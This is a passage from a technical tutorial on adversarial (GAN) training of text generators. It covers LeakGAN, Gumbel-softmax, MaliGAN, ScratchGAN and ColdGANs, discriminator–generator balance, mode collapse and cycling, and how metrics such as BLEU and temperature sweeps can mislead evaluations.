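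In LeakGAN's generator, a manager network takes the discriminator's features of the text so far and outputs a goal, which is a direction in which the features should move. A worker network combines the latest goals with the words so far to choose the next word. Training favors manager goals that led to high scores and rewards the worker when the features move in the direction of the recent goals. The worker therefore gets guidance at each word, but LeakGAN still uses completions to estimate the scores that train the manager. The generator also needs the discriminator's feature network to write text, even after training.

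Guo and colleagues found that LeakGAN's advantage over earlier systems grew with sentence length, as they had hoped. But LeakGAN was already ahead before adversarial training began, which they attribute to its manager-worker design, so its results don't isolate the effect of a better adversarial reward.

A simpler part of LeakGAN also deals with tiny rewards. In each batch of $B$ texts, the program replaces the reward with

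$$\sigma\left(12 \left(0.5 - \frac{\text{rank}}{B}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and the highest-scoring text has rank 1. In a batch of four, the rewards are always 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002, even if the original scores were all below one in a billion. This requires almost no computation and, as Lu and colleagues note, is easy to add to other systems. But it discards the size of the differences, so a batch of four nearly equal texts gets the same spread of rewards as a batch with one clear winner.

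### Replacing words with blends

Another approach restores the derivative by replacing the sampled word with a mixture of words. The Gumbel-softmax method, which Jang and colleagues introduced, starts from an exact way to sample a word. The program draws a random number $g_i$ for each word from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the word's raw score $u_i$, and picks the word with the highest total. Picking the highest has no useful derivative, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth version:

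$$y_i = \frac{\exp((u_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((u_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The result is a set of weights that sum to 1. The discriminator receives a blend of words mixed according to these weights instead of a single word, so backpropagation can run from its score through the blend to the generator.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a real word. Suppose two words have totals of 2 and 1 after the program adds the noise. At $\tau = 1$, the blend is 73% of the first word and 27% of the second. At $\tau = 0.1$, it is more than 99.99% of the first. At $\tau = 5$, the split is 55% to 45%.

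Low temperatures give nearly real words but unreliable gradients. The derivative of the first word's weight with respect to its total is $y(1-y)/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this is 0.0005 in the example but 2.5 when the two totals are equal, so most samples barely change the generator and a few near-ties cause very large updates. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but these are computed on text that looks nothing like real words. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, without reaching zero.

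At any temperature above zero the gradient is biased, because the score of a blend is not the average of its words' scores. Suppose a discriminator scores word A at 0.9 and word B at 0.5, and the generator writes A 20% of the time and B otherwise. The average score is 0.58, and raising A's share to 30% would increase it to 0.62. But the discriminator learns to penalise blends, which never appear in the reference texts. If the penalty is $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is A's share, a blend with 20% A scores 0.42 and one with 30% A scores 0.41. The gradient then pushes the generator away from A, even though the discriminator scores A higher than B.

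Taking more samples doesn't correct this kind of error. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same technique independently, explains that the gradients are biased for the original discrete problem but unbiased and low-variance for a continuous substitute. The method works well only to the extent that solving the substitute also solves the original.

A variant called straight-through Gumbel-softmax passes the discriminator only the single word with the largest weight, but computes the gradient as if it had passed the blend. The discriminator then scores real words, but the gradient is still an approximation.

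Gumbel-softmax did well in Jang and colleagues' own tests. In one, a network predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using 20 internal variables with ten options each. The loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with the policy gradient (lower is better). But a text generator's vocabulary has thousands of options. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato tried Gumbel-softmax for adversarial sequence generation, on strings of up to 12 characters such as "x + x - x/x". They lowered the temperature from 5 to 1 over the first half of training. They also slightly blurred the real strings, which made them more like the generator's blends. The generator learned some of the alternating pattern, but many of its strings broke the grammar, and Kusner and Hernández-Lobato presented the results as a proof of concept.

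*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes an even simpler relaxation that doesn't sample words. A convolutional network turns random noise into 32 sets of character probabilities, one for each position in the text. The discriminator receives these probabilities directly during training, and the program picks the most likely character at each position only afterwards. This is easy to build, but the output contained frequent spelling errors, probably because the network chose each character independently. *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (2017) identifies the same weakness and replaces the convolutional generator with a recurrent one, so that each character depends on those before it.

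In their survey, Lu and colleagues found such relaxations much less reliable than SeqGAN and its variants, and the relaxations seldom produced readable text. Three of the survey's five authors had worked on SeqGAN, so the comparison was not entirely independent, but published experiments with relaxations had also not gone far beyond toy problems.

### Weighting texts by how much the generator underuses them

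Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, kept the policy gradient but changed the reward. Their system, MaliGAN, relies on a rearrangement of the formula for a perfect discriminator, $D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))$:

$$\frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the toy language, A's score of 0.615 corresponds to a ratio of $0.615/0.385 = 1.6$, equal to its 80% share of the reference texts divided by its 50% share of the generator's texts.

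Using this ratio as the reward turns the policy gradient into maximum likelihood training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \nabla \log q(x)\right] = \sum_x p(x) \nabla \log q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\nabla \log q(x)]$$

The factor $q(x)$ from the averaging cancels the one in the denominator, leaving an average over the reference texts. Statisticians call this use of weights importance weighting. It lets us use samples from one distribution to estimate an average over another.

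The identity also implies that, with a perfect discriminator, MaliGAN would follow the same average gradient as ordinary maximum likelihood training, but with more noise and a second network to train. Any improvement would therefore have to come from an imperfect discriminator. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggest that a discriminator could help by generalising, giving useful scores to good texts that are missing from the training set, while maximum likelihood training learns only from the texts in it.

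The ratio is also unstable. A score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and a score of 0.999 gives 999, so one text could dominate an update. MaliGAN therefore divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. If four poor texts score 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, their normalised weights are about 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting the average weight, 0.25, leaves $-0.15$, $-0.05$, $0.05$ and $0.15$, so the generator can still learn from the better texts in a poor batch. Normalising reduces variance but introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the batch grows.

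The full version of MaliGAN adds completions like SeqGAN's. It also starts training by giving the generator the first words of real sentences to finish, then gradually gives it fewer of them. It normalises the weights among completions of the same opening so that one very successful text doesn't dominate the batch.

On a standard collection of news sentences, Che and colleagues reported a test perplexity of 138.2 for maximum likelihood training, 125.3 for basic MaliGAN and 123.8 for the full version. Basic MaliGAN thus achieved most of the gain without completions, which took so much computation that the experiment left out sentences of more than 35 words. Che and colleagues think MaliGAN was less prone to overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training texts. This would fit the small dataset and explain how MaliGAN could achieve a better perplexity than maximum likelihood training,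 which optimizes that measure directly.

### The approach that lasted

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. They used small recurrent or convolutional networks and usually generated single sentences. Current language-model training generally applies the policy gradient with one reward for the whole answer, without generating completions of each prefix. Ziegler and colleagues were already training models this way in 2019.

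A common method is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are $-0.3$, $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$. Every word in an answer gets that answer's advantage, which is again a crude way to assign credit within a text. But a large pretrained model already writes many acceptable answers, so the scores in a batch differ in useful ways from the start, unlike in SeqGAN without its maximum likelihood stage. A discriminator can supply these scores just as a reward model does.

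The table compares the methods. Bias means error that remains however many samples the program averages, measured against the objective in the second column.

| Method | Objective and type of gradient | Variance | Bias | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text reward | Average score; policy gradient | High, lower with a baseline | None | One score per text |
| SeqGAN | Average score; policy gradient | Lower with more completions | None | Several completions of every prefix |
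| RankGAN | Average ranking score; policy gradient | Lower with more completions | None | Completions, plus reference and comparison sentences |
| LeakGAN | Average score; policy gradient with leaked features | Reduced by completions and rank-based rewards | Some, since the worker trains on a substitute reward | Completions, plus discriminator features at every word |
| MaskGAN | Discounted sum of word scores; policy gradient | About ten times lower with the critic | Little, since the critic only supplies a baseline | One discriminator pass per text, plus the critic |
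| Gumbel-softmax | Average score; backpropagation through blends | Low at high temperatures, high at low ones | Yes, smaller at low temperatures | Backpropagation through both networks |
| Direct softmax outputs | Average score; backpropagation through probabilities | Low, since no word is sampled | Yes | Backpropagation through both networks |
| MaliGAN | Likelihood of reference texts; weighted policy gradient | Reduced by normalising the weights | Some, from normalising and an imperfect discriminator | One score per text, plus completions in the full version |

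## Keeping generator and discriminator in balance

If the discriminator is much stronger than the generator, it scores every generated text close to zero, which gives the generator little to learn from. If it is too weak, it gives high scores to text that looks little like the references, and the generator then writes more of it. Noise in the gradient makes both failures harder to spot.

### When every text scores near zero

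Suppose a generator in the toy language writes only "It rain today" and "today today today". Neither appears among the reference texts, so $p(x) = 0$ and a perfect discriminator scores both 0, even though the first is only two letters short of a correct sentence. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a review, summarises the general result, which Arjovsky and Bottou published in 2017. If real and generated examples don't overlap, some discriminator can separate them perfectly, and its gradient is zero.

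A real discriminator generalises from its training examples and would probably score "It rain today" a little higher, but the difference may be too small to matter. If four texts score 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 and the program subtracts their average from each score, the largest advantage is 0.0015. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the largest advantage is 0.3, which is 200 times larger.

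In the logs, the discriminator's accuracy approaches 100%, the average score approaches zero, and the samples stop improving. Zhang and colleagues' question-answering runs stalled in this way. The size of the updates may not reveal the problem, because GRPO, a common form of the policy gradient, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Both sets of scores above therefore give advantages of $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$. This makes a weak signal usable, but if the tiny differences are random, it amplifies the randomness just as much.

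Other remedies also change the reward. *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text* (2018) tests two from earlier systems, LeakGAN's ranking within each batch and MaliGAN's ratio. The ratio hardly changes small scores unless it is also normalised, as it is in MaliGAN. Taking the logarithm works better for small scores because it spreads them apart. For example, 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but their logarithms differ by 2.3. However, a text that scores $10^{-10}$ gets a reward of $-23$ and can dominate its batch.

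For this reason, some recent systems accept a weaker signal to keep rewards bounded. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared four ways to turn the score into a reward and chose the score itself because it always lies between 0 and 1. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead clips each token's reward to a fixed range.

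Another option is to update the discriminator less often. Damani and colleagues update it only when its accuracy on the latest generator output falls below 80%. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) starts with one discriminator update for every five generator updates. After 200 steps, the recent average of the adversarial reward determines when the discriminator is updated. The generator may still learn from a discriminator that is updated less often. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a discriminator could give useful gradients even when its scores were far from 1 for real text and 0 for generated text, as long as the two groups scored differently.

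But *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations* recommends several discriminator updates per generator update, on the grounds that a single update leaves the discriminator undertrained and easy to exploit. The advice conflicts because the right ratio depends on the two networks and their learning rates. In ScratchGAN, which used one discriminator update per generator update, the best discriminator learning rate on news text was about 100 times the generator's. A rule based on measured accuracy can adapt to such differences, while a fixed ratio has to be retuned for every new setup.

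### Collapse and cycling with two sentences

If the discriminator instead changes too slowly, the generator has time to concentrate on whichever output scores highest. In the toy language, if the scores stay fixed at 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, the generator does best by writing only A, and this would be true even if A scored only slightly higher than B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising the average reward tends to concentrate a model on a few outputs, and that flaws in the reward are only part of the explanation.

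Once the generator writes only A, the retrained discriminator scores A at 0.444 and B at 1.0, so the generator now earns the most reward by writing only B. Retraining the discriminator on that output raises A's score to 1.0 and lowers B's to $0.2/1.2 = 0.167$, so the generator switches back to A.

| Round | Generator writes | Average score before retraining | Average score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
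| 1 | Only A | 0.615 | 0.444 |
| 2 | Only B | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| 3 | Only A | 1.000 | 0.444 |
| 4 | Only B | 1.000 | 0.167 |

The generator never settles on the reference mix of 80% A and 20% B because it changes too much between retrainings of the discriminator, even though the discriminator is perfect after each one. If the generator's share of A shifted by only five percentage points per round, it would rise from 50% to 80% in six rounds and stop there, because both sentences would then score 0.5.

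*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the same problem in terms of who moves first. If the generator chooses a distribution and the discriminator then responds, the generator does best by matching the references. If the discriminator moves first, the generator does best by always producing the highest-scoring output. Training alternates between small updates to each, so it isn't guaranteed to behave as if the generator moved first.

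The average score can reveal which network is behind. Damani and colleagues derive that, against a perfect discriminator, the generator's average score is

$$\sum_x q(x) D^*(x) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_x \frac{(p(x) - q(x))^2}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

The last sum is never negative, so the average can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when $q$ equals $p$. In the toy language, it is 0.45 for the untrained generator and 0.444 for one that writes only A. The scores of 0.615 and 1.0 in the table are possible only because the discriminator is out of date. Real discriminators are imperfect, but an average that stays well above 0.5 suggests that the generator is exploiting an outdated one.

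### Why collapse is hard to reverse

The table assumes that the generator can jump straight from A to B. With a policy gradient, it first has to sample B. If it writes A with probability $a$, the average push on A's raw score is

$$a(1 - a)(D(A) - D(B))$$

For the untrained generator, the push is $0.25 \times 0.33 = 0.08$. For a generator that writes A 99% of the time, an up-to-date discriminator scores A at 0.447 and B at 0.952, so the push is $0.0099 \times (-0.505) = -0.005$. This correction is about 16 times weaker than the untrained generator's push, even though the gap between the scores is larger. If the generator never writes B, there is no correction.

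*Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (2023) gives a similar example with continuous data. Half the real data cluster around 1 and half around 4, but the generator produces only numbers around 4. It produces these numbers twice as often as they occur in the real data, so the best discriminator scores all of them at about 1/3. Because the scores are the same, they give the generator no signal about which way to move.

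*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. Partial collapse can be easy to miss in text. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of scientific abstracts against a fixed language-model judge, and 125 of 128 final samples were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The reward had risen steadily and the wording still varied, so neither would have revealed the problem, but a measure of how much the abstracts differed in meaning did fall.

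The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits collapse. For a fixed reward, the best distribution under this penalty is proportional to $q_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the scores above lead to 96% A when $\beta = 0.1$ and 58% A when $\beta = 1$. How much variety the generator keeps therefore depends on $\beta$ and the starting model, and only a $\beta$ of about 0.24 would give the 80% found in the references. *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text* reports that teacher forcing, which trains the generator to predict the next word of real text, effectively reduced collapse. With teacher forcing, the generator still trains on real examples of B even when it has stopped writing B.

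### Cycling in real text

With real text, the generator usually cycles between features, such as length or a favourite phrase. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely. Giving the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training more stable and raised the reward for quality, but the generator no longer got feedback on anything the description left out.

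When the reward repeatedly rises and falls, the generator may be finding a new weakness each time, which the discriminator then corrects, or it may be returning to old weaknesses that have reappeared. Testing the current discriminator on old samples helps distinguish these cases. If it still recognises them as generated, the generator can't regain its reward by exploiting the same weaknesses again.

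Replay is meant to preserve this ability by also training the discriminator on old generator output. Suppose the toy discriminator trains on all past rounds equally. After one round of only A and one of only B, the history is half A and half B, so A scores 0.615, B scores 0.286, and the generator switches to A. A third round, all A, changes the scores to 0.545 and 0.375, and a fourth changes them to 0.516 and 0.444. After a fifth, the history is 80% A and both sentences score 0.5. Replay has removed the swings in the score, but the latest generator still writes only A. The generator also needs small updates, so that it settles before it reaches the point of writing only one sentence.

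Damani and colleagues draw half of the discriminator's generated examples from recent output and half at random from all output so far. Bou and colleagues also replay earlier output, and they skip discriminator updates when the discriminator's accuracy is high. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

### ScratchGAN

Early text systems mostly avoided these failures by training with maximum likelihood first and then making only small adversarial changes. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested whether adversarial training could train a text generator without this pretraining. Their model, ScratchGAN, had no likelihood pretraining, although it did use word vectors learned from other text.

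The reward for each word is $2D - 1$, which lies between $-1$ and 1. The generator therefore gets a signal at each word, even when the finished sentence would be easy to recognise as fake. The best discount factor on news sentences was 0.23, which means the next word's score counts for 23% and the one after that for 5%. The reward thus depends almost entirely on a few neighbouring words.

Each update uses 512 texts for news and 768 for Wikipedia. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 64 texts to 512 makes the gradient about 2.8 times less noisy. Large batches also help prevent collapse. If a toy generator writes B 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 contain no B. All the texts in such a batch score the same, so the generator can't learn which sentence to write more often. With 512 texts, this happens in 0.6% of batches.

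The third ingredient is regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its training examples. ScratchGAN randomly drops parts of the discriminator's input, penalises large parameters and normalises the values inside the network. Without regularisation, a discriminator can memorise the reference texts and treat every other text as fake, however good. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues saw their discriminators overfit quickly on small datasets.

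"Training Language GANs from Scratch" added these ingredients one at a time to a system resembling SeqGAN. The larger batch helped most, and regularisation also helped substantially. The paper measured progress with an embedding distance, which uses a pretrained network to turn sentences into vectors and then compares the distribution of generated vectors with that of real ones. A lower distance means a closer match. The distance was 0.084 for the earlier type of system without pretraining and 0.015 for ScratchGAN. Across 50 runs with different random seeds, ScratchGAN's distance averaged 0.018 with a spread of 0.0008, and no run collapsed or diverged.

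ScratchGAN's results were mixed compared with maximum likelihood training. On EMNLP2017 News, the standard collection of news sentences, its perplexity was 154, against 42 for the maximum likelihood model. This means it typically gave the correct next word in real text less than a third of the probability that the maximum likelihood model did. ScratchGAN did slightly better on embedding distance.

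De Masson d'Autume and colleagues chose the ScratchGAN checkpoint with the best embedding distance on validation data and the maximum likelihood model with the best perplexity. Each model scored better on the measure used to select it. Perplexity also favours maximum likelihood training, which optimises it directly. But the maximum likelihood model's lead in perplexity is large, ScratchGAN's lead in embedding distance is small, and ScratchGAN's samples include phrases like "our job quickly learn the shape and get on that way". ScratchGAN is good evidence that adversarial training can be stable without pretraining, but much weaker evidence that anyone should prefer it to maximum likelihood training.

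Several plausible ideas didn't help. Groups of discriminators did no better than one, and training against past versions of the networks brought no improvement. Making five discriminator updates per generator update also failed, as did starting with a simple discriminator and switching to a more complex one.

### ColdGANs

Scialom and colleagues investigated whether the way the generator samples its training texts causes instability. They used maximum likelihood to train T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, to summarise news. They then trained discriminators on summaries sampled at different temperatures and tested each discriminator on summaries sampled at the other temperatures.

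A discriminator trained on summaries sampled at temperature 1 gave new samples of the same kind a 0.23 chance of being human-written. But when the generator picked the most probable word at every step, the same discriminator gave its summaries a 0.76 chance, almost as high as the 0.79 it gave human summaries. A discriminator trained on those most probable outputs had the opposite weakness, giving temperature 1 samples a 0.84 chance.

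A likely reason is that ordinary samples contain odd words. Scialom and colleagues cite Holtzman and colleagues' finding that sampling at temperature 1 picks a word from the unreliable tail of the distribution within about three words on average, and almost certainly within 20. A discriminator can learn to detect such words, which the most probable outputs don't contain. People usually read outputs close to the most probable ones, which are the ones the discriminator classifies badly.

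ColdGANs therefore sample at a low temperature and train the discriminator on the same kind of samples. The program still has to estimate the gradient for the generator at temperature 1, so it uses importance weighting, as MaliGAN does, and multiplies each text's contribution by

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\hat{q}(x)}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the distribution it actually sampled from. If a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of two words from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06, the weights are 0.85 and 3.4. The second word now appears less often but counts for more when it does.

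A text's weight is the product of its words' weights, so a text with two such unlikely words has a weight of about 11.6. To stop a few texts from dominating an update, Scialom and colleagues clip the weights at 5. A correction term, based on samples at temperature 1, restores what clipping removes and keeps the gradient unbiased. They also replace 1% of the discriminator's training examples with old generator output, because discriminators were worse at recognising samples from one epoch earlier.

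The best version draws 90% of its samples with Holtzman and colleagues' nucleus sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens. Used alone, this would give some texts a probability of zero and break the importance weights, so the program draws the other 10% at a temperature of 0.2 without a cut-off.

Scialom and colleagues tested ColdGANs on writing news sentences without a prompt, generating questions about a passage, and summarising news. On the first task, ordinary adversarial training did worse than maximum likelihood, while ColdGANs did better across the full range of trade-offs between quality and variety, as measured by word overlap. The table gives results for the other two tasks. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference, and higher is better.

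| Training of T5-small | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Summaries, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 | 15.94 |
| Adversarial, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 | 13.23 |
| Adversarial, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 | 16.04 |
| Adversarial, nucleus mixture | 20.55 | 40.61 | 16.86 |

On summaries, ordinary adversarial training lost about 4 points of ROUGE-L, while the low-temperature version gained 0.4 over maximum likelihood. Careful sampling therefore helped mostly by preventing damage. With BART, a larger model, the gains over maximum likelihood were even smaller. BLEU-4 on questions rose from 22.68 to 23.05, and ROUGE-L on summaries rose from 40.90 to 41.12. Three people also rated BART's questions from 1 to 5. Fluency rose from 3.80 to 4.36, relevance hardly changed, and the score for whether the passage answered the question fell from 4.11 to 4.01.

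The evidence that replay helps is weak. Removing it lowered BLEU-4 by 0.03 on questions and 0.14 on summaries, and slightly improved single-word overlap on questions. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.09, so the 0.03 drop is too small to be meaningful. Removing the clipping lowered every score, including BLEU-4 on questions, which fell by 0.41.

### What to monitor

It helps to log the raw scores and their spread within each batch, the length of the texts, and how much the texts differ in meaning. The discriminator's accuracy is more informative when measured separately on reference texts, new output and old output. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the generator matches the references or that the discriminator is too weak to see the difference. To find out, we can train a new, preferably larger discriminator on the current output. If it separates the texts easily,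 the old one was too weak.

| Symptom | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 100%; all generated texts score near zero | Discriminator too far ahead | Skip its updates while accuracy is high, regularise it, rank or normalise the scores, or pretrain the generator |
| Accuracy near 50%, but a fresh discriminator does much better | Discriminator too weak | Train it before the generator starts, update it more often, or use a larger one |
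| Updates vary widely; results depend on the random seed | Noisy gradient | Larger batches, a baseline, bounded rewards, or a reward at each word |
| Average score stays well above 0.5 while texts become more alike | Mode collapse | Update the discriminator more often, take smaller generator steps, strengthen the drift penalty, or add maximum likelihood updates |
| Score rises and falls while length or another feature swings back and forth | Cycling | Smaller generator steps, replay of old output, or removing that feature from the discriminator's input |
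| The generator's most probable outputs score far higher than its ordinary samples | Discriminator trained on the wrong kind of sample | Sample at a low temperature for both networks, with clipped importance weights |

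## Measuring whether adversarial training improved the text

Early papers on adversarial training reported better text than maximum likelihood training produced, but mostly on measures of quality that didn't account for variety. A generator can score well on such measures by writing a narrower range of safe sentences, and lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect without further training. When researchers accounted for this in 2018, the reported advantage disappeared. Later studies of adversarial systems built on pretrained models provided better evidence, including thousands of human judgements, but left some doubt about the sampling settings of their baselines.

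### Scores that need no raters

Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN partly on artificial data. They gave a small recurrent network random parameters and treated its output as the reference text. This network, called the oracle, assigns a known probability to every sequence, so it can score the generator's output exactly. The score is the average negative log-probability, and lower is better. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that this score does not measure variety, so a generator that always writes the same highly probable sequence would beat better models.

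Real text has no oracle, so Yu and colleagues used BLEU, counting how many of the output's short runs of words occur anywhere in a corpus of real sentences. If the corpus contains "She baked bread in the oven" and "He parked the car in the garage", every three-word run in "She baked bread in the garage" appears in it. A generator that repeats one good sentence also gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore added Self-BLEU, which compares generated sentences with each other. A lower score is better because high overlap means little variety.

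A language model can also score generated text. The forward score measures how improbable the generated text is under a model trained on real text. The reverse score trains a new language model on generated text and tests how well it predicts real text. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) used 100,000 generated samples for the reverse score. If the generator never writes about sport, the new model will predict real sports sentences badly, so the reverse score reflects variety as well as quality. However, it also depends on how good the new model is, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues warn that both scores may favour generators trained as language models.

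The embedding distance that ScratchGAN's developers used summarises each set of sentence vectors by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the vectors spread out:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_p - \mu_q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_q - 2(\Sigma_p \Sigma_q)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $p$ stands for the reference texts and $q$ for the generated ones. If each vector were a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance would be $(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2 + (\sigma_p - \sigma_q)^2$. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 for the reference texts and 0.2 for the generated ones, it is 0.64, so a loss of variety shows up even if every sentence is good. But the formula compares only means and spreads. If half the reference texts lie at $-1$ and half at 1, they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Generated texts that follow a bell curve with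 the same mean and standard deviation get a distance of zero, although most of them lie where there are no reference texts.

### How the scores can be fooled

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested BLEU on a 5-gram model, which picks each word according to which words followed the previous four in the training text. It scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, while the training data scored 20.73. Its Self-BLEU-5 score was 19.73 against 20.73, which suggested that its text was slightly more varied than real text. Yet its samples were very poor. The model copies the statistics of five-word runs, which are all that BLEU-5 measures, and nothing makes the end of a sentence fit its beginning.

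Caccia and colleagues found the same weakness in a neural model. When they adjusted the temperature so that the model's BLEU scores matched those of real news text, it wrote sentences such as "it's no more than the amount of money we have of the decades". To get good samples consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text. A score above that of the training data therefore means that the generator sticks to common phrases, not that it writes better than humans.

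Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested several measures by damaging real text on purpose.

| Damage to real text | BLEU | Embedding distance | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some topics removed | No clear change | Much worse | Worse |
| Words deleted | Slightly worse | Much worse | Worse |
| Words swapped | Clearly worse | Slightly worse | Worse |

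Self-BLEU also failed to detect the loss of topics. The embedding distance changed only slightly when words were swapped, probably because the network that produced the vectors had learned to ignore word order. A generator that memorised the training set and output random samples from it would get a perfect score on all of these measures.

Human raters usually see one sentence at a time, so they can't tell when a generator keeps producing the same few good sentences.

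### The temperature sweep

The quality and variety of a generator's text both depend on the sampling temperature. Caccia and colleagues show this with a maximum likelihood model of news text. At a temperature of 2, the grammar breaks down. At 1, sentences are mostly grammatical but often incoherent. At 0.7, they are good and still varied, and at 0, the model always writes the same sentence. Comparing two generators only at temperature 1 therefore measures each at a single, arbitrary temperature setting.

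Their alternative, the temperature sweep, works as follows:

1. Train each generator, then leave its parameters alone.
2. Generate a set of texts at each of several temperatures.
3. Compute a quality score and a variety score for every set.
4. Plot the two scores against each other, which gives a curve for each generator.
5. Compare the curves. If one generator has higher quality at every level of variety, it is better. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the task needs.

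Tuning every published system was impractical, so Caccia and colleagues built one adversarial system, RL-GAN, in which they could switch the main techniques on and off. These included maximum likelihood pretraining, LeakGAN's leaked features, a reward for each word, a learned baseline and alternating adversarial and maximum likelihood updates. They ran 300 trials with different settings for each dataset. The maximum likelihood model used the same code with adversarial training switched off and got only 50 trials, so any unfairness in the search favored RL-GAN.

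The table gives scores on the oracle task. Those of the adversarial systems come from their own papers.

| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1, maximum likelihood scores worst, which is consistent with the claims for adversarial training, but at 0.4 it easily beats all three adversarial systems. At 0.001, it has the best score of all, although it writes practically the same sequence every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore also measured variety, using the probability that each generator gives to unseen oracle text. They varied the temperature of RL-GAN and the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, and maximum likelihood had the better curve of quality against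 variety throughout.

This undid the earlier claims because lowering the temperature also reduces the number of odd words in the samples. A temperature of 0.5, for example, changes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. If adversarial training makes the same change, the temperature setting could have achieved it without any extra training. Adversarial training is worth doing only if it gives better text at the same level of variety. Caccia and colleagues saw the generator's variety drop sharply as soon as adversarial updates began, so a quality score alone would have shown an improvement.

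Results on real text were similar. On news sentences, LeakGAN scored 27 on BLEU-5 and 51 on Self-BLEU-5, while maximum likelihood at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, with 32 and 41. On image captions, the two had identical BLEU scores, but LeakGAN's captions were more alike, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 51 against 38. RL-GAN also did worse than maximum likelihood across the sweep, on both BLEU and the language-model scores. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias does less harm on these tasks than the difficulty of adversarial training.

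One objection is that temperature is a crude control, because it changes each word's probabilities separately. Caccia and colleagues tried two alternatives: one discards improbable sentences, and the other keeps only the most probable partial sentences. Both gave slightly better text for the same variety but were less practical, and maximum likelihood still did better than RL-GAN. A more serious limitation is that the curves are based on automatic scores, including BLEU, whose faults the same paper demonstrates.

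### Two further comparisons from 2018

Semeniuta and colleagues included human ratings but didn't vary the temperature. They trained simplified versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN on 600,000 short English sentences, using up to 100 trials to choose each model's settings. They then retrained each model seven times with the best settings, because a single good result could come from a lucky random seed. Three people rated each of 200 samples per model from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity, and real sentences scored 4.27.

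| Generator | BLEU-4 | Embedding distance | Forward score | Reverse score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 20.4 | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 22.5 | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, a reward at each word | 19.2 | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN, with completions | 21.3 | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| LeakGAN, simplified | 21.0 | 0.352 | 35.9 | 99.5 | 3.22 |

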